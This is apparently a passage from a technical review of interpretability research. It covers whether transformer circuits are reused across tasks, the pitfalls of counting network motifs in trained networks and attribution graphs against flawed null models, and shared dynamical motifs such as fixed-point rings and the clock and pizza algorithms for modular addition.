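The full intervention introduced no new mistakes, but it is not a practical repair because the experimenter has to know which colours are wrong. We learn little about the circuit from the figure for the negative mover head, since that head makes the model less likely to output whatever it attends to. The result for the inhibition heads is more informative. The mover heads paid less attention to the wrong colours, as the name circuit predicts, and their contribution to the right answer roughly tripled. The link from inhibition to copying therefore worked in a task where the model does not normally use it.

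Merullo and colleagues suggest that the inhibition heads may act too early, before the model has identified which object the question is about. A model that ran the same layers twice might use these heads on the second pass.

### Tests in newer models

Later work has made the 78 percent figure harder to interpret. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) extracted circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. When they used attention heads and whole MLP blocks as nodes, even unrelated tasks such as addition and science questions had similar circuits. With one of their two methods, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit, and with the other method by 5.4 points more. Two tasks can therefore share components because every task needs them, without sharing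 an algorithm.

This criticism applies only partly to the older result. Merullo and colleagues counted only attention heads, whereas most of the overlap in the newer circuits came from MLP blocks. In one Llama model, 14 of the 17 components shared by all six tasks were MLP blocks. Merullo's team also checked what the shared heads did and predicted the effect of changing them. The criticism applies most strongly to claims based only on overlap.

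Smaller nodes made the circuits more specific but less consistent. When Li and Subramani used individual neurons, removing a task's own circuit did 27 to 29 points more damage than removing another task's. But the neurons that recurred across examples of a task made up only about 4 percent of the circuit for a typical example. Preliminary results with sparse autoencoder features were similar. The circuits also depended on the method used to find them. Circuits that two methods found for the same task agreed less than circuits that one method found for two different tasks.

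Other tests found partial reuse. *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs* (2026) reports that two styles of prompt for the same task shared 73 percent of the heads that represent the task, while unrelated tasks often used different heads. In *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (2026), searches on different kinds of relation found different sets of heads for a model's tendency to repeat material from the prompt, but those sets had a common component that transferred between subjects. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that the indirect-object circuit survived changes in the prompt but gained extra input edges, and cautions against assuming either reuse or failure in a new setting.

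Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, tested six models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, on the indirect-object task. Removing a single head destroyed at least 80 percent of the preference for the right name in all three Qwen2.5 models, whereas the Pythia models required removing two to five. Induction was also more concentrated in Qwen2.5, where removing two to six heads had the same effect as removing 22 and 28 in the larger Pythia models. Venkatesh attributes this concentration to a design in which groups of heads share some weights, but the two families were also trained differently.

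These removals do not show that Qwen2.5 uses the inhibit-and-copy pattern. In the two larger models, the crucial head for names is in the first layer, so no earlier inhibition head can send it a signal. Removing the first layer's attention also destroyed almost all recall of facts in those models. The head may therefore do basic processing that many tasks need, as Li and Subramani suggest. A closer replication would change the attention of candidate inhibition heads and check whether particular mover heads responded.

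Even when two tasks use the same heads, the connections between those heads can act differently. Mohapatra and Bassett (2026), in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, gave five open models prompts with identical facts about which arrows join the points A, B and C. They asked the models either whether a path runs from A through B to C or whether an arrow runs directly from A to C. They slightly changed the output of one head and measured the response in later parts of the model.

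In every model, the pattern of influence changed with the instruction. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the first head's effect on the second went from −0.0145 for the path question to 0.001 for the direct one, while the first head's effect on a third more than doubled. These figures include the effects of everything between the heads, so they do not describe single edges.

Mohapatra and Bassett also changed the task inside two models without changing the written prompt, by editing an early activation. The same heads then responded to different facts. Predicting how one head would affect another from measurements made under the current task, instead of from an average over both tasks, reduced the prediction error by 53.6 percent in Gemma-2-9B but by only 5 percent in Qwen3-14B.

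The weights stayed the same, much as the wiring of the galactose system did when D-fucose changed the system's response. If a connection can be negative in one task and close to zero in another, a triangle of heads may be an incoherent loop in the first task and no loop in the second. A researcher who labels such a triangle therefore has to specify the task as well as the signs of the connections.

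## Counting patterns in trained networks

Researchers recognized most of the patterns in InceptionV1 and in language models by eye. A few have treated an artificial network as a graph and compared how often small patterns occur in it and in randomized copies, as Milo and colleagues did for cells. But artificial networks have a lot of built-in order that gene networks lack. Designers arrange the neurons in layers and choose which layers to connect, and whoever draws the graph chooses which links are strong enough to include. Each of these choices produces patterns, so a high Z-score may not reflect anything the network learned.

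### The patterns that layers allow

In the simplest artificial networks, links run only from each layer to the next. This rules out feedback loops and two-way links, which need a link that runs backwards, and feedforward loops, which need one that skips a layer. Only three of the 13 connected three-node patterns remain: the chain (X→Y→Z), the diverging pattern, in which one node acts on two others, and the converging pattern, in which two nodes act on a third.

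The counts of these three patterns depend only on the nodes' degrees. If a node has i incoming and o outgoing links, then, adding over all nodes,

chains = Σ i × o

converging patterns = Σ i(i − 1)/2

diverging patterns = Σ o(o − 1)/2

Randomized copies of a layered network that keep its layers and every node's degrees have exactly the same three-node pattern counts as the original. Counting three-node patterns in such a network therefore gives no information beyond the degrees.

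Larger patterns can vary, but only 10 of the 199 connected four-node patterns can occur in a layered network where each link joins adjacent layers. Eight have three links and no closed ring. The other two are rings of four links. Each step around a ring goes up or down one layer, and the last step has to return to the start, so two steps go up and two go down. Two steps up followed by two down give the bi-parallel, in which one node acts on two others that both act on a fourth. Alternating steps up and down give the bi-fan. Both are network motifs in biology, but in a layered network they are the only four-node rings that can exist.

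### A small classifier before and after training

Zambra, Maritan and Testolin (2020), in *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks*, counted patterns in small classifiers before and after training. Their main network had 31 inputs, hidden layers of 20 and 10 neurons, 4 outputs, and 860 weights. They trained it on two artificial datasets with four classes each. The features formed a branching hierarchy in one dataset and four separate groups in the other.

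The networks also differed in how their starting weights were set. The "Normal" method drew small random numbers with the same spread everywhere. The Xavier method adjusted the spread to the size of the layers, and the orthogonal method required the weight matrices to be orthogonal. All the networks learned to classify their training data perfectly.

Zambra and colleagues fitted a bell curve to the weights and discarded those near its centre, which removed most of them. They treated the remaining weights as links and computed Z-scores with a standard motif-counting program. The four-node profiles were similar across both datasets and all three initialization methods, with the same two patterns the most significant. The team calls these the diamond and the bi-parallel, and notes that both are common in signalling networks inside cells. Their diamond appears to be what Milo and colleagues called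 the bi-parallel, and their bi-parallel is probably the bi-fan. If so, the two most significant patterns are the only two four-node rings possible in a layered network.

Zambra, Testolin and Maritan (2019) report in the preprint of *Emergence of Network Motifs in Deep Neural Networks* that the same two patterns were already the most significant before training. This is strong evidence that learning did not create them. Weights drawn independently at random contain no structure beyond the architecture, so a null model that preserved the layers and the degrees should have given Z-scores near zero.

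The real network most likely has an excess of four-link rings because the randomized copies did not preserve its layers. A copy that preserves only degrees can connect an input directly to the second hidden layer, or connect two neurons in the same layer. Its links therefore have 2,044 possible places, compared with 860 in the real network, so four of them form a ring less often.

Zambra and colleagues themselves say that some of their motifs might appear because of "unavoidable initial imprinting" by the network's layout. They suggest starting from a network in which the usually rare patterns are common, then checking whether training removes them. The preprint's abstract described the final wiring as "primarily shaped by learning dynamics", and the published version dropped "primarily".

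The cut-off for weak weights can also create structure. With the Xavier method, typical weights between the last two layers start out about 1.9 times as large as those between the first two, because the last layers are smaller:

√((31 + 20)/(10 + 4)) ≈ 1.9

If one cut-off applies to the whole network, a larger share of links will survive near the output, and rings will be more common there. Zambra and colleagues found a more pronounced starting profile with the Xavier and orthogonal methods than with the Normal method. The networks with more pronounced profiles also learned faster, and the team suggests that ready-made motifs helped. But the Xavier and orthogonal methods also start with larger weights, which can change the speed of learning regardless of motifs.

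Training changed some of the counts. Networks whose initial weights were drawn from a normal distribution changed most, and the counts of five-node patterns differed between datasets. Larger networks, including one trained on handwritten digits, gave similar results. Zambra and colleagues could not tell whether the five-node differences reflected what the networks had learned or were partly noise from training.

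### Pruned flight controllers

Zahn, Daniel and Kutz (2025), in *Motif distribution and function of sparse deep neural networks*, avoided one of these problems by comparing layered networks only with other layered networks. They trained 350 networks on 10 million simulated hawkmoth flights to predict the forces the moth needs to move between states. All the networks had the same design, with four hidden layers, but different random starting weights.

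Zahn and colleagues then pruned the networks by repeatedly removing the smallest weights and retraining. The remaining weights were the links to count, since each network had been retrained to work without the others. At the highest pruning level, 98 percent, about 6,600 of each network's 330,512 weights remained. For each network, the team generated 1,000 random networks with the same number of neurons in each layer and the same number of links between layers.

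After this much pruning, every measured pattern was far from its random average, typically by more than ten standard deviations. Chains of three and four neurons were rarer than in the random networks, while converging and diverging patterns, bi-fans and bi-parallels were more common. The profiles were similar across the 350 networks, and Zahn and colleagues suggest that motif distributions may encode what a network does.

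But their random networks did not preserve each neuron's number of incoming and outgoing links, so the three-node results only show how unevenly the links are spread. Suppose two neurons have ten incoming links in total. If each has five, there are 10 + 10 = 20 converging patterns. If one has nine and the other has one, there are 36. An excess of converging patterns therefore means some neurons have far more incoming links than others.

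The shortage of chains has a similar explanation. If one neuron has five incoming and five outgoing links and another has one of each, they form 25 + 1 = 26 chains. If the first has five incoming and one outgoing, and the second has one incoming and five outgoing, they form only 5 + 5 = 10. In the pruned networks, neurons with many incoming links must therefore have tended to keep few outgoing ones. A histogram of degrees would show this more directly than a count of chains.

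The number of rings could be more informative, because degrees do not determine it. But hubs also inflate this number, and the null model does not account for hubs. Zahn and colleagues could rerun the count with each neuron's degrees held fixed. The counts of converging and diverging patterns could then no longer vary, so their Z-scores would be undefined. Any remaining excess of bi-fans would reflect how the neurons are wired together, not just how many connections each one has.

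Training probably caused the uneven degrees. If the starting weights are independent random numbers, removing the smallest ones before training leaves a random selection of links in each layer, much like the null model. It is less clear that the unevenness has anything to do with flight. All 350 networks learned the same task with the same architecture and pruning schedule, so their similarity could come from any of these. To link the profile to the task, researchers would need networks of the same design trained on a different task. Zahn and colleagues propose another useful comparison, with networks pruned at random and then retrained.

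They also found that the Z-score for three-neuron chains stopped falling at around 88 percent pruning, and inferred that a network needs a minimum number of chains to work. But the Z-score also depends on the average and spread of chain counts in the random networks, which change as pruning removes links, so a constant Z-score does not imply that the number of chains has reached a minimum.

### Feedforward loops in attribution graphs

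Language models have skip links, so feedforward loops can occur in them. The most direct attempt to count these loops uses Circuit-Motifs, a tool by Michael J. Kenney listed among the community projects on the interpretability platform Neuronpedia (2026). In February 2026, Kenney used it on 99 attribution graphs for prompts in nine categories, such as arithmetic, code and factual recall. The results appeared in a forum post that the forum's automated filter rejected under a rule against writing that relies on language models. The rejection did not concern the count itself, but the results are best treated as preliminary.

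The graphs had 24 to 433 nodes. Kenney compared each one with 1,000 rewired copies, which were supposed to keep every node's in-degree and out-degree and to point every link from an earlier layer to a later one.

| Pattern | Result | Average Z |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward loop | More common than chance in all graphs | 25.7 |
| Open chain | More common in 97 percent | 19.8 |
| Five patterns with two-way links | Rarer in 99 to 100 percent | −15 to −17 |
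| Feedback loop | Rarer in 98 percent | Negative |

These results cannot come from the null model that Kenney describes. If every link in a copy points to a later layer, the copy has no feedback loops or two-way links, so the average and standard deviation of the counts across copies would both be zero. The real graphs have none either, so the Z-score would be 0/0, which is undefined. A Z-score of −15 is possible only if the randomized copies contained two-way links, so at least some of their links must have pointed backwards.

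The result for chains leads to the same conclusion. Rewiring that preserves each node's degrees also preserves the number of two-step paths, so in graphs without cycles or two-way links, each additional feedforward loop means exactly one fewer open chain. The two patterns must therefore have equal and opposite Z-scores, but Kenney found both to be more common than expected by chance in nearly every graph. In the graph for a prompt asking how to make a bomb, feedforward loops scored 19.0 and chains scored 7.9, but the score for chains should have been −19.0.

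This matters for the headline result because random graphs whose links can point either way have fewer feedforward loops. The bomb graph has 69 nodes and 876 links. It therefore has 52,394 possible groups of three nodes and 2,346 possible pairs, of which 37.3 percent are linked. If the links are placed at random but all point downstream, every triangle is a feedforward loop, and the expected number is

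52,394 × 0.373³ ≈ 2,700

If the links can point either way, some of them double up as two-way links, and only 30.4 percent of pairs have a single one-way link. A quarter of the triangles made of one-way links are also feedback loops. The expected number falls to

52,394 × 0.304³ × 0.75 ≈ 1,100

So direction alone makes feedforward loops about two and a half times as common, although nothing in either graph was learned. Keeping each node's degrees reduces the difference, because early nodes have mostly outgoing links and late nodes have mostly incoming ones. By a rough estimate, the factor falls to 1.4, still enough to give a large Z-score in a graph of this size. An average Z-score of 25.7 against these copies therefore does not establish that feedforward loops are unusually common in attribution graphs, though they may well be.

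Correcting the direction of the links would leave another problem. Each feature in an attribution graph belongs to a particular token in the prompt. Because only attention links different positions, features at the same position may be more likely to link to one another. If a graph's features fell into two equal groups by position and linked only within their own group, the graph would have about twice as many triangles as one with the same number of links placed at random among all the features. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues raised a similar problem about the distance between neurons in the worm.

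Kenney also found that the motif profiles of different kinds of task were very similar, with cosine similarities from 0.90 to 0.998, where 1 is a perfect match. A correct null model would make such similarity almost inevitable. Each additional feedforward loop removes one chain, one diverging pattern and one converging pattern, so the counts of all four patterns depend on a single number. The rescaled profile can therefore only be (0.5, −0.5, −0.5, −0.5) or its opposite. It would be better to compare tasks by the ratio of loops in each graph to loops in its randomized copies.

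How researchers build the graph affects the profile about as much as which model they choose. On one prompt, the profiles of Claude Haiku, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B had similarities of 0.86 to 0.91. Changing only the cut-off for weak links in a single graph gave similarities of 0.84 to 0.99. The type of substitute network also had an effect. Kenney compared graphs of the same 21 prompts made with two types, one whose features write to many later layers and one whose features each write to a single layer. Open chains scored higher than feedforward loops in 13 of the 21 graphs made with the first type, but feedforward loops scored higher in all 21 made with the second.

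The tool can also list the strongest individual loops in a graph, which requires no null model. The graph for the Dallas prompt contains an incoherent feedforward loop, in which a "say a capital" feature in layer 14 excites a feature in layer 16 through one in layer 15 but also inhibits the layer 16 feature directly. Kenney interprets this as limiting the general idea of a capital while the specific answer, "Austin", becomes dominant. Intervening on the direct link could test this interpretation.

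### Building motifs into a network

Other researchers have asked what motifs do in artificial networks instead of how often they arise. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging network motifs to improve artificial neural networks*, analysed 882,000 motifs with two inputs and one output. These came from a database the team built, so the number doesn't measure how often motifs arise in networks. Zhang explains in *A 1,805-day exploration revealing how network structure shapes artificial neural networks* that the team built the database because it could not control the wiring of evolved networks precisely enough.

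The work began in 2020, when the team noticed that networks produced by an evolutionary algorithm differed in how fast they learned and how well they tolerated noise, and that these differences seemed to be related to the wiring. They compared coherent and incoherent feedforward loops, along with a control they call a collider, in which both inputs act on the output but not on each other. They first tested single motifs with many parameter settings, then tested them while the parameters changed gradually. Finally, they tested the motifs as parts of whole networks, which included 97,240 training runs in networks with fixed wiring.

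Networks of coherent loops first learned the parts of a task where the output changes most steeply. Networks of incoherent loops learned more evenly and were more resistant to noise, both during training and afterwards. A simple case suggests why. If the three nodes pass on their inputs without thresholds, the effect of X on Z is

slope = w(X→Z) + w(X→Y) × w(Y→Z)

If every weight is 1 or −1, the two routes through a coherent loop add up to a slope of 2 or −2, while those through an incoherent loop cancel to 0. Coherent loops therefore tend to respond steeply to X, which also amplifies noise in X.

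*Bio-inspired network structures for next-generation AI*, a statement from KAUST, the university that led the project, connects the finding to the abundance of incoherent motifs in nature. Unlike the counting studies, Zhang and colleagues varied the motif and measured the effect. Their experiment, like a synthetic circuit in a bacterium, shows what a pattern can do, but it does not show that ordinary training produces incoherent loops or that a network containing many of them is robust for that reason.

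*Functional building blocks of neural networks*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML 2026, takes a similar approach. It models all 13 three-node patterns as components, sorts them into three levels by their dynamics, and embeds chosen proportions of them in recurrent networks. A recurrent network feeds its activity back into itself at the next time step, so feedback loops and two-way links are possible. Depending on the mixture, the motifs made the networks more robust or more flexible. Recurrent networks are also a fairer place to look for biological motifs, since the architecture does not exclude most of the patterns in advance. But here too, the researchers chose the proportions instead of letting them emerge from training.

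Another paper at the conference, Deng and Jin's *The Connectome of a Large Language Model*, compares a language model's organization with that of the cortex. Deng and Jin extracted 16,384 features from each MLP layer of two small Gemma 3 models and linked features that were active together across a million tokens of text. The resulting networks had four properties that neuroscientists have described in the cortex, including tightly knit communities, highly connected hubs and short paths between most nodes.

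These are properties of the whole network, and they give little information about motifs. As in protein networks, the links have no direction, so feedforward and feedback loops look the same. It may also contain extra triangles for a purely mathematical reason. If the links represent correlations, and A has a correlation of 0.8 with B and B has one of 0.8 with C, the correlation between A and C must be at least

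0.8 × 0.8 − (1 − 0.8²) = 0.28

Strong links between A and B and between B and C make a link between A and C more likely, even if A and C don't influence each other. This doesn't happen in a connectome made of synapses, so similar clustering in the two kinds of network can have different causes.

### Separating architecture from training

A small change to the biologists' method gives a better null model for layered graphs. The program swaps the targets of two links only if the links share a starting layer and an ending layer. This keeps every link pointing downstream and preserves each node's degrees and the number of links between every pair of layers, including links that skip layers. For attribution graphs, the two links should also connect the same pair of token positions. No randomized copy will then contain patterns that the architecture forbids, and researchers can leave those patterns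 out of the results.

Even a comparison with this null model does not establish that training caused an excess. Researchers also need to compare the trained network with other networks that went through the same steps.

| Possible cause of a pattern | Control that removes it |
|---|---|
| Direction, layer order and skip links | Swaps that preserve the layers at both ends |
| Hubs | Copies in which every node keeps its degrees |
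| Links within one token position | Swaps that also preserve token positions |
| Starting weights, cut-offs and the method of finding features | An untrained network analysed in the same way |
| General effects of training | A network trained on shuffled labels |

When comparing a trained network with an untrained one, researchers should keep the same number of links in each rather than use the same weight cut-off. Training usually makes some weights larger, so a fixed cut-off would give the trained network more links and so more of almost every pattern. For an attribution graph, researchers would have to retrain the substitute features on the untrained model's activations.

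Shuffling the labels means randomly reassigning the answers among the examples. The network gets the same inputs and the same kind of training, but it can only memorize the answers because there is no rule to learn. If a motif is as common in this network as in one trained on the correct labels, the real task did not produce it. A language model has no separate labels, but researchers could train one on text with the words in random order, which keeps word frequencies and removes the grammar.

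These comparisons can also show that architecture and training both contribute. *Single-unit activations confer inductive biases for emergent circuit solutions to cognitive tasks* examines recurrent networks with different activation functions. Networks using tanh represented their tasks differently from networks using ReLU or a related S-shaped function. The differences remained when the researchers shuffled the connections and appeared even in untrained networks, but training made them larger. Looking only at trained networks would have made the whole difference seem to come from learning.

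Another approach is to use exponential random graph models, as biologists do, which can also test patterns that seem to be missing. *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models* (2020) describes a candidate "anti-motif", a pattern that is unusually rare in a gene network. Networks simulated from the fitted models also contained few or no examples of it, so its rarity did not need a separate explanation. Attribution graphs lack feedback loops simply because information in a forward pass never returns to an earlier layer.

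To test whether training produces feedforward loops in language models, researchers could run the same prompts through a trained and an untrained copy of one model and compare the number of loops in each with the number in randomized graphs that preserve layers, degrees and token positions. If the ratio of real to random loops is about the same in both copies, the loops come from the architecture or from the way researchers draw the graph. If the ratio is higher in the trained copy, training has added loops, and a third copy trained on shuffled text could show whether the structure of language was responsible.

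## Patterns defined by computation instead of wiring

Counting feedforward loops compares only wiring, so it misses patterns shared by networks that are wired differently. Biologists have disputed how far a gene circuit's wiring determines its function. Researchers who train many artificial networks can ask the converse question of whether networks that perform the same function need the same wiring. Most of the evidence comes from recurrent networks that perform many small tasks and from networks that do modular arithmetic.

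### Fixed points

The state of a recurrent network is the list of its neurons' activations at one moment. The state and the current input determine the next state, so the network's activity traces a path through a space with one dimension per neuron.

In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) define a dynamical motif as a recurring pattern of activity that carries out a particular computation, such as an attractor, a decision boundary or a rotation. An attractor is a set of states that nearby states move towards, which lets it hold a memory. A decision boundary separates states that end up in different attractors. A rotation moves activity from directions that don't affect the output into directions that do.

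A single neuron connected to itself is enough for an attractor and a decision boundary. Let its activation h change as

dh/dt = −h + tanh(wh + u)

where w is the weight of the connection and u is an outside input. A fixed point is a value of h at which dh/dt is zero. With w = 2 and u = 0 there are three, at 0 and at about 0.96 and −0.96. A neuron that starts at 0.1 rises to 0.96, and one that starts at −0.1 falls to −0.96. The neuron therefore remembers which side of zero it started on, and zero is the decision boundary.

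With w = 0.5, zero is the only fixed point and the memory is gone, although the wiring diagram still has one node and one positive arrow. With w = 2, a strong input (u above about 0.53) also leaves only one fixed point, the positive one.

For networks of hundreds of neurons, Driscoll and colleagues hold the input constant and have a computer search for states that hardly change from one step to the next. The search minimizes

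q = ½ |h − f(h, u)|²

where f(h, u) is the state that follows h. They then work out whether a small push away from each fixed point shrinks, grows or persists. The answer can differ by direction.

### One ring for several tasks

Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 tasks modelled on experiments with people and animals. A network receives a stimulus (a direction on a circle), a signal to wait or respond, and a signal that identifies the task. In the MemoryPro task, it has to store the direction after the stimulus disappears and then output it. In MemoryAnti, it has to output the opposite direction.

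In a network trained only on MemoryPro, the network's state settles on an approximate ring of fixed points during the memory period. Its position on the ring stores the stimulus direction. When the signal to respond arrives, the ring rotates into dimensions of the state space that the output weights read.

To test whether two situations use the same ring, the team mixed their inputs:

u = (1 − α)u₁ + αu₂

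They raised α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and found the fixed points at each step. They counted the relevant fixed points as one motif if they moved smoothly and kept their stability. The ring persisted through the change from remembering to responding. In a network trained on both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, it also persisted through the change from the first task to the second. The network's activity differed between the two tasks while the stimulus was present, but it then used the same ring for both.

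The test works better for finding shared motifs than for ruling them out. Even if fixed points jump or vanish along the straight path between two inputs, they might change smoothly along another path.

In a network trained on all 15 tasks, tasks that required remembering a direction shared a ring, while two tasks that required remembering a category shared a pair of separate attractors. Driscoll and colleagues also measured how strongly each neuron's activity varied with the stimulus in each period of each task, and found that periods with similar demands relied on similar neurons. This grouping was similar across 48 combinations of design choices. It was also more similar among trained networks than between trained and untrained ones, so the inputs and architecture alone do not explain it. A shortage of neurons does not explain it either, because networks almost ten times as large, trained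 without noise, still shared fixed points.

When activations could not be negative, separate clusters of neurons handled different computations. In networks with tanh, which allows negative activations, similar groupings of tasks appeared, but they lay along combinations of neurons instead of in separate clusters. A search for modules among individual neurons would therefore find the groupings in only some of these networks.

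### Removing and reusing motifs

If tasks share a motif, damaging it should harm those tasks and spare the others. Driscoll and colleagues silenced one cluster of neurons at a time. Silencing the cluster most active in delayed responses harmed only tasks with a delayed response. In the MemoryPro task, silencing it barely moved the fixed points while the stimulus was present, but in the response period the ring no longer rotated far enough for the output to read it. Clusters do not match motifs exactly, because the boundaries between clusters depend on a somewhat arbitrary threshold, and for two motifs the team had to silence a pair of clusters together.

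Knowing which motifs a network already contains helps to predict what it can learn quickly. The team trained networks on some tasks, froze all their weights, and then taught them MemoryAnti by adjusting only the new task's input weights, one per neuron. MemoryAnti requires a network to remember the direction of a stimulus and respond in the opposite direction. Networks that had learned just two tasks, one requiring the memory and the other the reversal, learned it about as fast and as well as networks that had learned all 14 other tasks. Networks whose earlier tasks lacked the reversal learned slowly and unevenly, and those with no earlier training did poorly. Tasks that needed a motif of their own, such as judging whether two stimuli match exactly, benefited less from earlier training.

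Fixed-point analysis suits these tasks because the inputs stay constant within each period. *Computation-through-Dynamics Benchmark*, which adopts the 15 tasks as a standard test, gives this as a reason for using the method. Driscoll and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss much of the computation when inputs change continuously, and that their tasks produced no repeating cycles of activity.

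### Later work on dynamical motifs

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* (2026) describes a ring-like memory in another network trained on 15 tasks from this family. Unlike the ring in the previous network, this one did not persist into the response period, because the states collapsed towards a single fixed point when the waiting signal was off.

Hazelden (2026), in *Disentangling Computation in Multi-Task Neural Networks with the Green's Operator*, compared tasks by how a small push to the network's state spreads over time. A two-neuron example shows why activity alone may not be enough. Suppose that at each step

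x becomes ax + cy

y becomes by

If y starts at zero, it stays there, so x follows the same path whether or not c is zero. Pushing y away from zero changes x only if the connection c is nonzero. Two networks can therefore have identical activity on every recorded trial and still differ in wiring.

In a network trained on the 15 tasks, Hazelden tested whether pairs known to share a motif had more similar responses to pushes than other pairs. The method ranked a sharing pair above a non-sharing pair 92 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But the figure was still 81 percent when Hazelden shuffled the motif labels while preserving the task periods, so much of the apparent success came from the timing of the tasks. A simpler measure based on how much each neuron's activity varied did slightly better, at 94 percent. The similarities between tasks also differed between networks,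 although memory for a continuous quantity and the integration of stimuli were among the most stable.

Two projects built reusable components into networks. Shan, Minni and Duncker (2025), in *Separating the what and how of compositional computation*, add recurrent components as new tasks arrive, and their network learns the tasks in sequence without losing its ability to do earlier ones. *Compositional meta-learning through probabilistic task inference* (2025) describes a method for inferring how to combine learned modules for a new task. Neither tests whether ordinary training produces such components.

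Related evidence comes from monkeys trained to switch between three related tasks. Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2025, *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces*) found that the same subspaces of neural activity represented information in several of the tasks. A subspace is a set of directions in the space of possible activity. A shared subspace is weaker evidence than a shared ring of fixed points, because different dynamics can occur in the same subspace.

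### Adding numbers on a circle

On a 12-hour clock, 10 + 3 = 1. This is addition modulo 12, in which only the remainder after division by 12 counts. Small networks can learn to add this way from examples, and they often place the numbers around a circle. The clock algorithm then adds angles:

1. Each number gets an angle of 30 degrees times the number, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90.
2. The two angles add up to 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30.
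3. The number at 30 degrees is 1.

A network stores an angle A as two coordinates, cos A and sin A, so it cannot simply add the angles. It has to use identities such as

cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B

which require multiplication. Attention can supply this. Nanda and colleagues reported the clock algorithm in a one-layer transformer in 2023.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found that a similar network with constant attention instead averaged the two points, a method they call the pizza algorithm. In the example, 10 is at (0.50, −0.87) and 3 is at (0, 1), so the average is (0.25, 0.07). This point lies inside the circle at an angle of 15 degrees. Doubling the angle gives 30 degrees, so the answer is again 1.

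The average can also fall on the opposite side of the centre, at 195 degrees for this answer. Doubling that gives 390 degrees, which is the same direction as 30. Each answer therefore has two opposite slices of the circle, as if someone had cut a pizza. A network can double an angle t approximately by using absolute values:

cos 2t ≈ |cos t| − |sin t|

Two ReLU neurons can compute an absolute value, as in the InceptionV1 circuit that merges edges of opposite contrast. The pizza algorithm uses absolute values, so it contains a small union over cases.

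The two algorithms differ in how strongly they support the right answer. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score for a candidate answer c is

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the pizza score is 0.26 for 10 + 3 but 0.97 for 7 + 6, which has the same answer. The factor is zero when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. The pairs 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 both average to the centre, so the pizza algorithm cannot distinguish their answers, 8 and 10.

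Networks compensate by using several circles, each with the numbers in a different order. Zhong and colleagues trained networks on addition modulo 59 and then removed all but one circle. In the network with constant attention, accuracy fell to zero for particular differences between the two numbers, as the pizza formula predicts. In the ordinary transformer, accuracy did not depend on the difference. With three circles, the constant-attention network was right 91.4 percent of the time and the ordinary transformer 100 percent.

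Zhong and colleagues varied the strength of attention and found a sharp transition from pizza to clock. Wider networks switched only at stronger attention, and many runs fitted neither account. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition, but by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion, only 34 percent of their one-layer transformers that solved the task had numbers arranged in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves.

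### The same family, different members

Modular addition is an example of a group, a set of operations in which doing one after another always gives an operation in the set. The 120 ways to rearrange five objects form another group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. The network represents operations a and b as matrices, multiplies them, and picks the operation c whose reverse comes closest to cancelling their combined effect. For modular addition the matrices are rotations, which gives the clock algorithm.

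A group can have several basic sets of matrices, and each set allows a separate circuit. For addition, the sets correspond to different circles. Chughtai and colleagues trained networks with two architectures on seven groups and concluded that all the networks used circuits from this family. But across 50 runs on rearrangements of five objects, networks with the same architecture and data learned different sets of matrices, and different numbers of sets. The researchers called this evidence for a weak form of universality, in which networks share underlying principles, but against a strong form, in which they learn the same features and circuits.

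Removing the main matrix product from the neurons' activity raised the network's error from almost zero to worse than random guessing. This shows that the network needs the product but is weaker evidence about how it computes the product. Together, the basic matrices can describe any function of the answer, so a network using a different method would also contain some of them. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, note that Stander and colleagues later analyzed networks trained on rearrangements under the same conditions and found a different mechanism, based on sorting the operations into classes called cosets.

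### One abstract algorithm

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock, the pizza and the coset circuits are versions of one procedure, modelled on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, a number from 0 to 11 is fixed by its remainders after division by 3 and by 4. The sum 10 + 3 = 13 leaves a remainder of 1 in both cases:

- The numbers 1, 4, 7 and 10 leave a remainder of 1 after division by 3.
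- The numbers 1, 5 and 9 leave a remainder of 1 after division by 4.

Each list is a coset, and only 1 is in both, so 1 is the answer. A circle with steps of 120 degrees can represent the first list, because numbers that differ by 3 land on the same point.

This works exactly only when the modulus has suitable factors, and 59 has none because it is prime. But if each step is 20/59 of a turn, three steps make 60/59 of a turn, so numbers that differ by 3 land about 6 degrees apart. That is close enough for one neuron to respond to several of them. McCracken and colleagues call such a group an approximate coset. A network with several circles can combine approximate cosets until one answer stands out.

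The theory predicts that the number of circles grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and the number in trained networks closely followed a logarithmic curve. When the team replaced neurons with the theory's idealized waves, the networks stayed accurate across many training settings, though the later layers of transformers needed a more complicated formula than the first layer. Because either test could have failed, these results do more than redescribe known circuits.

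In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of trained networks and disputed the split between clock and pizza. They took all the neurons that use one circle and examined their total inputs. In both the "clock" and "pizza" architectures, these inputs formed nearly the same disc, the shape produced by adding two points on a circle. They found this disc even in the trained models that Zhong and colleagues had published, and concluded that the pure clock does not occur in practice.

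A fourth architecture, which receives the two numbers side by side, formed a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus keeps the positions of both numbers:

(cos A, sin A, cos B, sin B)

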